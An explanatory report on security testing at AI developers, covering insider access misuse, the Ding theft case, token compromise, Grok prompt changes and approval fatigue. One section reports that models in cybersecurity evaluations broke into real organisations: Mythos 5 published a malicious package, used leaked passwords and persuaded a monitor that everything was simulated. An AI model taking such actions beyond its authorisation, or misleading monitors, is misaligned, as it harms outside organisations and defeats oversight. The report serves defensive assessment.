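
*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), by the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, concludes that the widely used standards a company might use to assess a data centre weren't designed for training AI, although many of their controls remain essential. The standards it examines include NIST's SP 800-53, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, a type of audit report on a service company's controls.

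Several of the gaps concern hardware. Standards tend to concentrate on traffic entering and leaving a data centre, but the chips in a training cluster exchange more data with one another than ordinary inspection tools can handle. Each server contains a small management computer that lets operators control it remotely, and an intruder who takes over the management network could spread through the whole cluster. The standards require too little protection for checkpoints, even though each one is a portable copy of the model. Developers buy their specialised hardware from a handful of suppliers, so they have little power to demand better security.

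FAI also finds that standards rarely require enough protection against emanations, the stray signals that equipment gives off and that a well-equipped spy might read from nearby. Outside classified facilities, few data centres have had reason to worry about them. FAI recommends starting from NIST's control set for high-impact systems and adding measures for AI. NIST's full catalogue includes controls for emanations and for searching rooms for hidden listening devices, but the high-impact set contains neither, so a company that follows FAI's advice would have to add both itself.

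The analysis compares documents and doesn't test any data centre. A site may go far beyond the standard it is certified against or fall short of it, depending on how well it is run. The gaps still make it hard for assessors to compare sites, because they have no agreed list to check.

### Testing a rented data centre

FAI limits its analysis to data centres with a single owner and a single tenant, but many AI companies rent their computing, which makes testing harder. The cloud provider controls the doors, guards and technicians, and it may itself rent the building and hire other firms to guard it, repair the servers and destroy old drives. A customer can't authorise a break-in at premises it doesn't control, as the Coalfire arrests showed. The provider has good reason to refuse one, because the same hall may hold machines belonging to other customers who haven't agreed to a test.

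Customers usually have to rely on audit reports instead. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant gives an opinion on controls that the provider has described. The accountant may confirm that the provider keeps a visitor log even if nobody has tried to get past the guard. People who write security standards also disagree about how far a developer should trust a cloud provider's staff.

A large customer can ask for a contract that requires the provider to run covert entry tests, let the customer's assessor watch and share the results. The contract could also let the customer choose some of its own retired drives and follow them to the shredder. A small start-up is unlikely to get such terms, but it can test its own procedures, including who can order a copy of the weights or ask the provider to admit a visitor. If a thief can send a visitor request from an employee's account, the provider's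 staff may escort the thief to the right rack.

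## How is misuse of properly granted access found?

A company can find misuse of properly granted access by comparing what people are able to do with what their work requires, and by looking for activity that their work doesn't explain. An employee who copies secret files from their own account leaves none of the signs that may reveal a burglar or hacker, such as a broken lock or a run of wrong passwords, because they are using the right password, a company laptop and genuine permission. An assessor therefore asks whether the person needed the access, and whether anyone would notice if they misused it.

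Methods for finding this misuse also matter for detecting outsiders, because someone who has talked the help desk into resetting a password looks like the account's owner to most of the company's systems.

### Starting with an ordinary account

In an assumed-insider exercise, the company gives a tester the account, laptop and badge of an ordinary employee or contractor to find out what the tester can reach. The company should request the account through its normal process for new staff. If an administrator sets it up by hand, the test will miss any permissions that new staff receive by default.

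The tester starts with everyday tools, such as the internal search engine, shared folders and chat channels, and looks for anything the role doesn't need. Old documents may contain passwords to other systems. The tester notes each file's name and location without reading personal data, and later asks the file's owner whether the role needs it. At the insurer, a labelling contractor needs only that week's batch of past claims. If a labeller's account can search every claim since 2019 or edit the library of payment rules, the insurer has a weakness, even if no labeller has ever tried to do either.

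The tester then checks whether anyone notices when files are copied. The company plants decoys, worthless documents that look valuable, and the tester copies them in growing numbers until someone reacts. If the first alarm comes after 300 files, the company knows roughly how much a careless thief could take, and it can repeat the test a year later to see whether the number has fallen.

A short test that goes unnoticed is weak evidence that a longer theft would too. If each day of copying had a 1 per cent chance of raising an alarm, a ten-day test would go unnoticed about 90 per cent of the time, but a thief who continued for 200 days would escape notice only 13 per cent of the time. This assumes that each day's chance of detection is independent of the others. If the defenders' software can't recognise the thief's method at all, continuing for longer doesn't make the software more likely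 to detect it.

Outside testers also know less than the staff they imitate. An engineer who has worked at a company for three years knows which project names matter and who keeps untidy folders. The company can partly make up for this gap in knowledge by pairing each tester with a willing long-serving employee.

### Reviewing permissions on paper

The exercise covers one or two roles, so it needs a desk review of every account alongside it. The reviewer compares the list of working accounts with the personnel department's list of current staff and the purchasing department's list of current suppliers. An account that matches neither list may belong to someone who has left. People who have changed jobs within the company are easier to miss, because their accounts are legitimate but may still carry permissions from every job they have held.

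Each supplier login should have a named owner inside the company, an end date that matches the contract, and a record of its last use. If several people at a supplier share one login, the logs can show what the account did but not who did it.

A list of permissions can still mislead a careful reader. It might show that a contractor belongs to a group called "evaluation tools" but not that the group's members can reach an unreleased model, so someone has to log in and test what the account can access.

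### The Claude Mythos Preview case

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered powerful enough to enable dangerous cyberattacks. It therefore limited access to selected partners, including Apple, Amazon and Cisco, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private channel on the chat service Discord had been using the model since the day it was announced.

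The account of how they got in comes from Bloomberg's reporting, which relied on an unnamed person and documents. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group used the credentials of one member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that they found the model by guessing its web address. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that they used details from an earlier data leak at Mercor, an AI start-up.

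The source gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that the group could use the model but weaker evidence of how it gained access. The source said the group used the model regularly but avoided cybersecurity tasks, a claim nobody outside the group has publicly confirmed. A group with worse intentions could have gained access the same way.

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of "unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no indication that the activity had extended beyond the vendor or affected its own systems.

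Public reports do not make clear whether the contractor's employee had permission to use Mythos. If so, the employee misused granted access by sharing it. If the permission covered only other models, the employee's account had more access than anyone had intended, and a correct guess at the address revealed the mistake.

Several checks might have prevented the access or revealed it sooner:

- A permission check for each model. The server refuses any account that isn't on the model's own list, even if the user has the right address. This would have stopped the group if the contractor's employee wasn't approved for Mythos, but not if they were.
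- A trial before the launch. A tester takes an ordinary contractor's account and the details that have already leaked, and tries to find the new model.
- A response to the earlier leak. Once outsiders may know how a company names its systems, it should stop using names that they could predict. This is cheap, though it only slows people down.
- A daily comparison of users with approved partners. During a limited release, the list may be short enough for one person to read.
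- An alarm for shared accounts. Software looks for one account in use from several places at once. The group could have avoided this by sending all its requests through one member's computer.
- A comparison of use with the job. An evaluator's account that spends every evening on hobby projects is worth a question, although evaluators have good reasons to try unusual things.

It isn't publicly known which of these Anthropic or its vendor already had in place. As far as the public record shows, the group's access came to light because someone told a journalist.

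### Linwei Ding at Google

The most detailed public record of an insider theft at an AI company comes from the prosecution of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in May 2019. Ding worked on the software that runs Google's AI data centres, so, like the engineer accused of planting a recorder at OpenAI, he had a reason to be there. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) states that Google restricted its most sensitive designs to employees, including Ding, whose duties related to them.

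According to the indictment, Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. The files included details of the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train large models. Ding did not tell Google that a Chinese start-up had offered him the post of chief technology officer in June 2022, or that by May 2023 he had founded his own company in China.

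Google had software to detect such transfers. Ding copied material into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes into PDF files and uploaded those. According to The Wire China's coverage of the trial, Matt Linton of Google's security team testified that this removed the authors' names and folder details that the software relied on.

The volume of records made the uploads harder to find. Google's software logged about six million uploads and downloads a day. If each of Ding's files counted as one event, they were roughly one in every two million events logged over the period. A rule that flagged one event in 100,000 would have given investigators 60 alarms a day, and Ding's files might not have been among them.

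Google's monitoring eventually detected one of Ding's uploads, which he made on 2 December 2023 while he was in China. An investigator called him by video on 8 December and thought he wasn't in the office, because the room was dark. It was one in the morning in China. Ding said he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted all the confidential material he held, and the investigator closed the case.

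Google already had records of the earlier uploads, since investigators found them when they searched Ding's history three weeks later. A company can test this step by planting older decoy uploads in the logs of an employee who has agreed to take part, sending its investigators a fake alert about that employee, and seeing whether they check the older logs before accepting the employee's explanation.

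The badge records were also wrong. Google's cameras showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at his California office on 4, 6 and 8 December, and the employee told Google that Ding had asked her to do it. The Wire China identifies her as Ding's intern, who testified that she didn't know he was raising money in China. She also said that employees often scanned badges for one another after Google introduced a return-to-office rule, so the rule had made the security records less reliable.

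Google's "Impossible Location Signal" was supposed to alert the security team when someone's badge and internet connection placed them in different locations. The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag the mismatch but doesn't explain why. An assessor can test such an alarm by having one willing employee log in from abroad while another scans the first employee's badge at the office.

In the end, an outsider exposed Ding by telling Google in late December that he had presented himself as the head of a start-up at an investors' conference in Beijing. Google suspended his network access about an hour later but left his laptop working. The next morning he entered the campus on a guest badge and deleted thousands of files from the laptop, and Google locked it half an hour later. Organisations should suspend an account and lock the device at the same time. FBI agents searched his home on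 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stand, though Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

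On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. The size of the fine is uncertain. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives $25,000.

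Ding's lawyers argued that the files were personal notes, and that prosecutors had no evidence that he passed them to anyone or opened them after the upload. The damage to Google may therefore have been small, but the slow detection is worrying. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet the first upload went undiscovered for 19 months. A careful thief with professional help would presumably have been harder to catch.

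### Access passed to outside AI tools

Programs can also be granted access, often by employees. For example, an employee who wants an AI assistant to summarise their email clicks a button to connect it to their work account. The account service lists the requested permissions, such as reading all messages and files, and the employee accepts. The service then issues the assistant a token, a long string of characters it uses in place of a password.

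The assistant can now do whatever the token allows, within the limits of the employee's own permissions. It can do this while the employee is away and without their hardware key. The token may keep working for months, even after the employee has stopped using the assistant. Anyone who breaks into the assistant's maker and steals its tokens can therefore reach users' accounts without deceiving the users.

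An attack on Vercel, a company that hosts websites and web applications, began this way in April 2026. In its security bulletin, Vercel (2026) confirms that someone gained unauthorised access to some of its internal systems, and traces the attack to a compromise of Context.ai, an outside AI tool that one of its employees used. The attacker used the tool's access to take over the employee's Google Workspace account, which held their work email and files, and from there got into Vercel's systems.

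The attack also harmed some of Vercel's customers, although they had never dealt with Context.ai. Vercel's later review found a small number of additional compromised customer accounts, and a few others that showed signs of compromise but appeared unrelated to the incident. Vercel completed its repairs and closed the case on 16 October, about six months after the attack.

The software that Cathedral's agents exploited at Anthropic also came from suppliers, but the company had chosen it for administration and sales. An employee can connect an AI tool on their own in a few seconds, and the security team may not hear of it. A reviewer can start with the account service's list of connected applications and ask who approved each one, what it can read or change, and when anyone last used it.

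Testers can also build a harmless application that requests far more access than it needs and have a willing employee try to connect it. If the connection succeeds, the company should change its settings to require an administrator's approval for new applications. This will annoy staff who want to try a new tool, and some will paste company documents into a personal account instead. The company can make this less likely by approving a few good tools in advance and answering requests within a day.

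### What the remedies cost

Least privilege means giving each person, supplier and program only the permissions that their current task requires. It limits what a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen token can reach. It also slows work, particularly in research, where people don't know in advance which document will help them. It would have done little to protect most of what Ding took, because his job required access to it. Two days after he resigned, Google's system did block him from opening some documents, so the restrictions had some effect.

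Expiry dates remove permissions that people no longer need. A contractor's access can end with the contract, and a token can stop working after 90 days unless someone renews it. But a company with 5,000 permissions that each last 90 days has to decide on about 20,000 renewals a year, or some 80 every working day, and managers faced with that many will approve them all. It makes more sense to set short expiry dates for the few permissions that could be used to do serious damage, and to let the others lapse when nobody has used them for a while.

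Two-person authorisation suits rare, important actions such as exporting model weights or editing a system prompt. Unreviewed system prompt changes have already caused trouble for xAI's chatbot Grok. Requiring a second person is impractical for reading documents, which an engineer may do a hundred times a day. The second person also has to be willing to refuse. Ding's intern scanned his badge because he asked her to, and she might have approved a file transfer for the same reason. The approver should therefore not report to the requester. A red team can test whether the approver will refuse by having a senior employee submit a request that clearly breaks the rules.

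Behavioural monitoring uses software to look for unusual activity, such as an employee suddenly opening hundreds of files from another team. It is the only one of these remedies aimed at people who misuse access they need, but it is also the most likely to lead to false accusations. Suppose that five of a company's 10,000 employees misuse their access in a given year, and the software catches four of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. Investigators would then question about 100 innocent people to find the four guilty ones.

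### Does monitoring do more harm than good?

Critics say monitoring damages trust and deters whistleblowers. An employee who knows the company records every file they open may stop reading outside their own project, which hurts research. The effect on whistleblowers could be worse, because someone gathering evidence of a safety problem behaves much like a thief. Both may open documents their job doesn't require, copy some of them and contact someone outside the company. Software can't distinguish them by motive, and the managers who receive its alarms may be the people the whistleblower wants to report.

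Supporters reply that AI developers hold things whose theft could harm people far beyond the company, and RAND counts insiders among the biggest risks. They can also point out that Google needed its logs to learn what Ding had taken. Without the logs, Google would have had only a tip about a conference talk and a signed statement that he had deleted everything.

The Ding case also supports the critics of heavy monitoring. Google recorded a vast amount about its staff, but it learned of the start-up from a person who decided to speak. Colleagues may notice a second job, an odd request or a sudden interest in someone else's project long before software does. If monitoring makes them feel like suspects, they may become less willing to report what they see, and the company could lose a better source of warnings than its software.

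Much of the disagreement is about what the company watches and who may look. Recording every transfer of model weights or secret designs intrudes far less than reading private messages or scoring employees' moods, and it covers what a thief most wants. Google's experience supports keeping records for later use over judging every event as it happens. The company can require two people to agree before anyone opens an individual's records, one of them from outside both the security team and the employee's line of management. A spy who uses only conversation and memory would leave nothing in the transfer logs, but reading everyone's messages wouldn't reliably catch that spy either.

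Staff also need a way to report concerns that isn't itself monitored. A promise of confidentiality isn't enough if the company's network records who used the channel. A red team can check by having a willing employee send a harmless report through the channel from a work laptop. The control group then asks the monitoring team to identify the sender. If the monitoring team can, the company should move the channel to an outside provider that staff can reach from their own phones, and repeat the test.

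## Which procedures fail under test?

Published tests and incidents show failures in the procedures for changing an AI system's instructions, isolating its tests from the internet, checking its decisions and responding to alarms. Most of the organisations involved already had a rule that should have prevented the failure. Reading the rule doesn't reveal a procedural weakness, because the weakness is a gap between the written rule and what happens in practice.

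An assessor can find gaps in a change-approval procedure by picking a change that reached the live system and looking for the original request, the reviewer's name, the test results and the time of each step. The sample should come from the live system's history, because a list of approved requests leaves out changes that nobody approved. Tracing changes this way takes little effort and deceives nobody, but a recorded approval doesn't show whether the approver read the change.

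An assessor can also attempt a harmless change that the rules forbid. At the insurer, a willing employee could try to add a blank line to a copy of the assistant's system prompt without a second person's approval. If the software saves the edit, the insurer's two-person rule depends entirely on people remembering it. The employee should also try the emergency procedure and an administrator's account, because companies often exempt these from the approval requirement so that someone can fix a fault at night.

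A company can run a tabletop exercise for events that are too rare to leave records and too dangerous to stage. The organiser might tell staff that the assistant has been paying false claims since midnight and ask each person what they would do next. The discussion may show that three people each expect one of the others to switch the assistant off. It won't show whether the switch works, so someone should also test the switch on a copy of the assistant.

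### Changing the instructions

In February 2025 someone at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, told its chatbot Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the system prompt without asking anyone to confirm it. Users could read the prompt, and xAI removed the new line after they pointed it out. Babuschkin said the system was working as it should, but it relied on users to notice a bad instruction after it had gone live.

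The second incident began at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, when someone changed the prompt for the version of Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. In a statement that VentureBeat reprints, xAI said that whoever made the change had circumvented its existing code review. The company didn't say who did it or how.

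Both accounts come from xAI, and they describe different weaknesses. In February, an employee was apparently able to change the prompt without anyone else's involvement. In May, someone bypassed an existing review process. Writing a review rule could have helped with the first problem but not the second.

After the May incident xAI promised three repairs, each of which an assessor could test.

| Promised repair | What it could achieve | Evidence that it works |
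|---|---|---|
| Publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code | Outsiders can spot a bad change after it goes live | On randomly chosen days, the published text matches everything the live system receives as instructions |
| Add checks so that employees can't change the prompt without review | A bad change never reaches users | Harmless unapproved changes fail, including at night and from administrators' accounts |
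| Have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock | A bad change stays live for less time | The team notices a planted odd answer and removes its cause within a set time |

A real incident tested the repairs within two months. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI updated code that feeds into Grok and brought back a set of old instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Grok then praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. the next day. xAI says it noticed the problem that morning. Even if staff noticed only at noon, the instructions stayed in place for about three more hours, so detecting the fault was only part of the difficulty.

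xAI didn't describe the July update as unauthorised. Somebody may have reviewed and approved it without realising which instructions it would restore. A check on edits to the prompt file could have worked perfectly and still missed this change, because the instructions arrived through other code. A company should therefore require review for anything that alters the text the model receives, whichever file it comes from.

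xAI's publication of its prompts also fell short. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the software developer Simon Willison pointed out that the line about political correctness didn't appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. He noted that xAI updated the public copy by hand and suggested automating the update whenever a new prompt goes live. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that xAI was still publishing prompts regularly late that year, unlike most of the developers it examined, but regular publication doesn't establish that the public copy is complete.

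Nobody outside xAI has been able to judge the second repair, the extra checks. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), released by Senator Hickenlooper's office, members of Congress from both parties asked the company which checks it had added. A list of new rules would be a weak answer, since xAI already had a rule in May. Much better evidence would be a log of changes the software refused, a list of accounts that can bypass review, and the results of an independent assessor's attempts to make an unapproved change.

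### Setting up a test

The Claude models that entered real organisations' systems were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, had built the exercises. The prompts wrongly stated that the models had no internet access.

Several routine precautions failed or were missing. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company's engineers normally check that a fictional company's name doesn't belong to a real one, but in this case they missed a little-known website with the same name. They also work under time pressure, usually with 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. Anthropic accepts in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that watching the logs live would have helped expose the problem sooner.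 The prompts also didn't specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. It changed its diagnosis in September, after studying the transcripts more closely and rerunning parts of them with altered evidence, and now identifies two faults in the models' conduct. One is biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other is recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

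Claude Mythos 5 showed both faults most clearly. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store most programmers use to install Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. The model then used passwords leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When researchers reran the episode with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

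Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed it was part of the exercise, because it was reachable and had the right name. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A third model, which Anthropic uses for internal research, broke into a system and stopped once it realised the system was real. Stopping may have been luck, since the model usually continued when researchers reran the episode.

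These findings support the view that the incidents needed both the human error and the models' conduct. Anthropic believes that none of them would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But the open connection wasn't enough on its own. Irregular says that in the exercise with the duplicated name, models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs. Some of those models may have solved the task without looking further, so this result is weaker evidence than the reruns, in which the same model behaved differently when researchers changed the evidence available to it.

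Models can also escape an isolated environment when nobody has left a connection open by mistake. In the incident that prompted Anthropic's review, OpenAI's models did so through a previously unknown flaw in the software.

Human decisions also contributed to the models' conduct. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it more usable, and the company released it. The decision seemed reasonable to the people who made it because the difference in test results was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic now considers removing the exercises a mistake that probably made the model less well behaved.

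How badly the models would behave elsewhere is uncertain. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. An automated tester was trying to provoke such actions, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. The models also correctly judged that these environments were fake.

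The incidents were hard to find afterwards. Irregular estimates that they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps in. At that rate, someone who read 1,000 transcripts chosen at random would have less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing one. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a batch containing a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company found it in August, then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

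In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks its partners to verify a test environment's isolation before every evaluation, confirm that the task can be solved, and use a monitor that ends the run if the model goes out of bounds. Prompts should give an order, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of making a claim that may be false.

A red team can test these repairs by safely recreating the original mistake. It connects a practice environment to a dummy server that imitates an outside website, then asks the staff to start an evaluation as usual. If the check before the run doesn't stop them, the company learns that the check can fail, and the test hasn't exposed anyone else's system. The team can then switch off that check to see whether the live monitor ends the run.

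### Approving what an AI proposes

Many companies rely on a person to approve what an AI system proposes. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it, can turn this safeguard into a formality. Repetition makes the problem worse, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention.

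Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That rate doesn't measure how well they review requests, since users would also approve 97 per cent if 3 per cent were dangerous and they refused exactly those.

Hyrax, a software vendor, reports that in Anthropic's test human reviewers caught 143 of 1,053 commands known to be dangerous, or 13.6 per cent, while an automatic classifier caught 937, or 89 per cent. Reviewers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, so fatigue explains only part of the failure. Shorter sessions would help a little, but reviewers probably also need requests that are easier to understand.

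Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish this comparison, because it was making the classifier the default for most of its plans. An independent experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), also found that people approve many requests they should refuse, though fewer than in Anthropic's test. It randomly assigned participants to different ways of controlling an agent that sometimes tried to do more than its task required. Participants who decided on requests as they arose approved 40.3 per cent of the overreaching ones they saw. They may have done better than Anthropic's testers because they had fewer requests to judge, but the tasks also differed.

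Another group in that experiment wrote its own permission rules in advance. Among the first 94 participants, this group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided case by case. The rule-writing group had only 16 people at that stage, so the true gap could be from about 10 to 40 points. When the rules left a decision to the user, these participants approved 66.8 per cent of the overreaching requests. Their rules had already filtered which requests they saw, so this rate doesn't show that writing rules made them careless.

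Reviewers' attention also depends on their working conditions. Among the software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), how closely they watched an agent depended on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and how much time and energy they had. Assessors should therefore test reviewers when they are busy and tired as well as when they are not.

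People who check a machine's warnings can also err by trusting their own view that nothing is wrong. Anthropic found that staff had dismissed some warnings about faulty training exercises as false alarms, so those exercises stayed in use longer than they should have. Software that replaces human checkers can also miss problems. Anthropic estimates that the classifier used in Claude Code would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions in its incident but only 7 per cent of the internal research model's.

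Another of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When researchers showed the monitor the actions and their results without the reasoning, it flagged about half. An assistant's confident explanation might persuade a human reviewer in the same way. This is worth testing because many companies show reviewers such explanations to help them.

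### Planting known errors

An assessor can measure how well people review by planting errors in their normal queue and counting how many they catch. Airport security already does this with software that occasionally adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag, then notifies the screener it was a test.

Suppose the insurer's claims reviewers handle 2,000 larger claims a month. Over one month, the assessor adds 40 invented claims, each with an error that a careful reader could find in the file, such as a repair invoice dated before the accident. The assistant recommends payment for all 40. The software hides this recommendation from the reviewer for a randomly chosen half of them. It also hides the recommendation on some real claims, so that a missing recommendation doesn't reveal the test.

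| Invented claims | Planted | Caught | Catch rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recommendation visible | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Recommendation hidden | 20 | 14 | 70% |

These results would give the insurer good evidence that the recommendation makes reviewers less careful, although the true difference in catch rate could be from roughly 10 to 60 percentage points. The insurer would also know that reviewers missed 6 of 20 errors without the assistant's help. If the assistant wrongly recommended paying 50 real claims a month, reviewers who caught 30 per cent of them would let 35 through.

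The assessor also has to count how many sound claims the reviewers refuse, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every planted error. The planted claims should be rare, because people search harder when they find errors often. They should also vary, or reviewers will learn to look only for one kind of error, such as a wrong invoice date. Someone in the control group must be able to stop payment on each planted claim and remove it from the insurer's records afterwards.

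The insurer might ask reviewers to record their own decision before they see the assistant's. This would take longer, so the insurer could start with the most expensive claims. It should then plant new errors to test whether the change worked, because reviewers may learn to enter a quick guess and wait for the recommendation.

### Noticing an attack and responding

CISA's red team has published detailed accounts of its months-long test attacks on organisations. The two organisations described here both depended on people to interpret alarms and act on them, though neither was an AI developer.

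*CISA Red Team's Operations Against a Federal Civilian Executive Branch Organization* (2024) describes an exercise that began in early 2023 without warning to the agency's defenders. The testers got in through a web server that was missing an available security update, and separately through phishing. They found an administrator's credentials stored without protection, took full control of the agency's Windows network, and from there reached a partner organisation. The defenders did not notice the intrusion for about five months.

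The causes were partly technical and partly organisational. The agency didn't collect and analyse its logs effectively. Its defenders worked in separate teams, and bureaucratic procedures slowed them down. They also looked mainly for known signs of attack, so they missed unfamiliar methods. After the testers told their contacts at the agency about the vulnerable server, the agency took more than two weeks to install the update and didn't thoroughly investigate whether an attacker had already used the flaw.

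The second exercise tested an organisation that runs critical infrastructure. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) reports that CISA's phishing attempt failed, but the testers got in through a web shell, a small program for controlling a web server remotely, that another company had left behind after an earlier security test. The testers took control of the organisation's network and reached several sensitive business systems. The defenders did find evidence of the early activity, but they didn't act on it promptly and failed to challenge much of what followed.

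CISA attributed part of this failure to the organisation's leaders. Their security team had identified a vulnerability, but they gave the repair a low priority because they misjudged how likely an attack was and how much harm it could do. Staff also needed more training and resources. Better detection software might have helped the federal agency, but it would do less for an organisation that doesn't act on warnings it already has.

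These were authorised tests on live networks, so they are strong evidence about the two organisations, but they don't show how often organisations in general would fail. The Claude incidents add a little evidence from real intrusions. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had detected the activity.

An assessor should record separately when the first alarm sounded, when a person read it, when someone with enough authority decided what to do, and when the attack stopped. At xAI in July 2025, there was a delay of hours after staff noticed the problem. A company can measure that delay by planting a harmless alarm at night and asking the person on duty to switch off a copy of the system.

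Organisations can use tabletop exercises to find out in advance who has that authority. CISA held two on AI security incidents in 2024, the first with more than 50 experts from government and industry. They led to the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), which describes what information about an AI incident organisations can voluntarily share with one another and how CISA handles it. This focus on sharing information suggests that communication between organisations was an important gap. But the playbook gives advice instead of scores, so it doesn't show how quickly the participants made decisions or how many were wrong.

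The response to the Claude incidents shows why communication is worth rehearsing. Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and identified three incidents the next day. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations the following Monday, and three days later it was still trying to reach one of them. Irregular has since called for developers and testers to agree in advance on how to share transcripts and other evidence. An AI company could rehearse this by telling staff on a Friday afternoon that one of its models has entered an outside organisation's database, and asking them to reach someone there before Monday.

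## How do these findings change what a technical test shows?

A technical test measures one route to a harm, and how much its result matters depends on the other routes. A model that resists almost every malicious email would protect the insurer's money well if every attack had to get past the model, but it does little if a phone call to the help desk can also lead to a false payment.

An attack tree is a diagram of these relationships, with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it branching off below. In an example from *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999), thieves can open a safe either by cutting through it or by learning the combination. But to overhear the combination, they must both listen in and get the owner to say it.

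### Alternative routes

Suppose that three routes lead to a false payment at the insurer. A malicious email misleads the model 2 per cent of the time, a caller deceives the help desk 20 per cent of the time, and there is a 10 per cent chance that a contractor's account has enough access to change the payment rules. Suppose also that success on one route doesn't affect the chance of success on another. These numbers are invented.

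An attacker who tries each route once has a 70.6 per cent chance (0.98 × 0.80 × 0.90) of failing on all three, and therefore a 29.4 per cent chance of succeeding on at least one. The table shows how this second figure changes if the insurer halves the chance of success on one route. In the right-hand column the model is much easier to mislead, while the other two routes start from the same probabilities.

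| Improvement | Chance of a false payment if the model starts at 2% | Chance of a false payment if the model starts at 40% |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 29.4% | 56.8% |
| Halve the model's weakness | 28.7% | 42.4% |
| Halve the help desk's weakness | 20.6% | 51.4% |
| Halve the contractor account's weakness | 25.5% | 54.4% |

With the stronger model, halving the help desk's weakness lowers the risk of a false payment about 12 times as much as halving the model's weakness. Even if nobody could mislead the model, the chance of a false payment would still be 28 per cent. With the weaker model, the insurer should work on the model first.

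A rate of 40 per cent is realistic for some models. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI attacker could trick AI personal assistants into sending money or revealing private information. Across 11 models, the attacker succeeded in 16.9 to 84.3 per cent of the Chinese-language tasks. These were long conversations, so a single email would probably succeed less often.

The number of attempts also matters, as it does in phishing. If each email independently has a 2 per cent chance of misleading the model, an attacker who sends 50 different emails has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Fifty calls to the help desk would probably attract attention. The insurer should therefore compare the chance of at least one success on each route, given the number of attempts an attacker could realistically make.

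### Chains and shared causes

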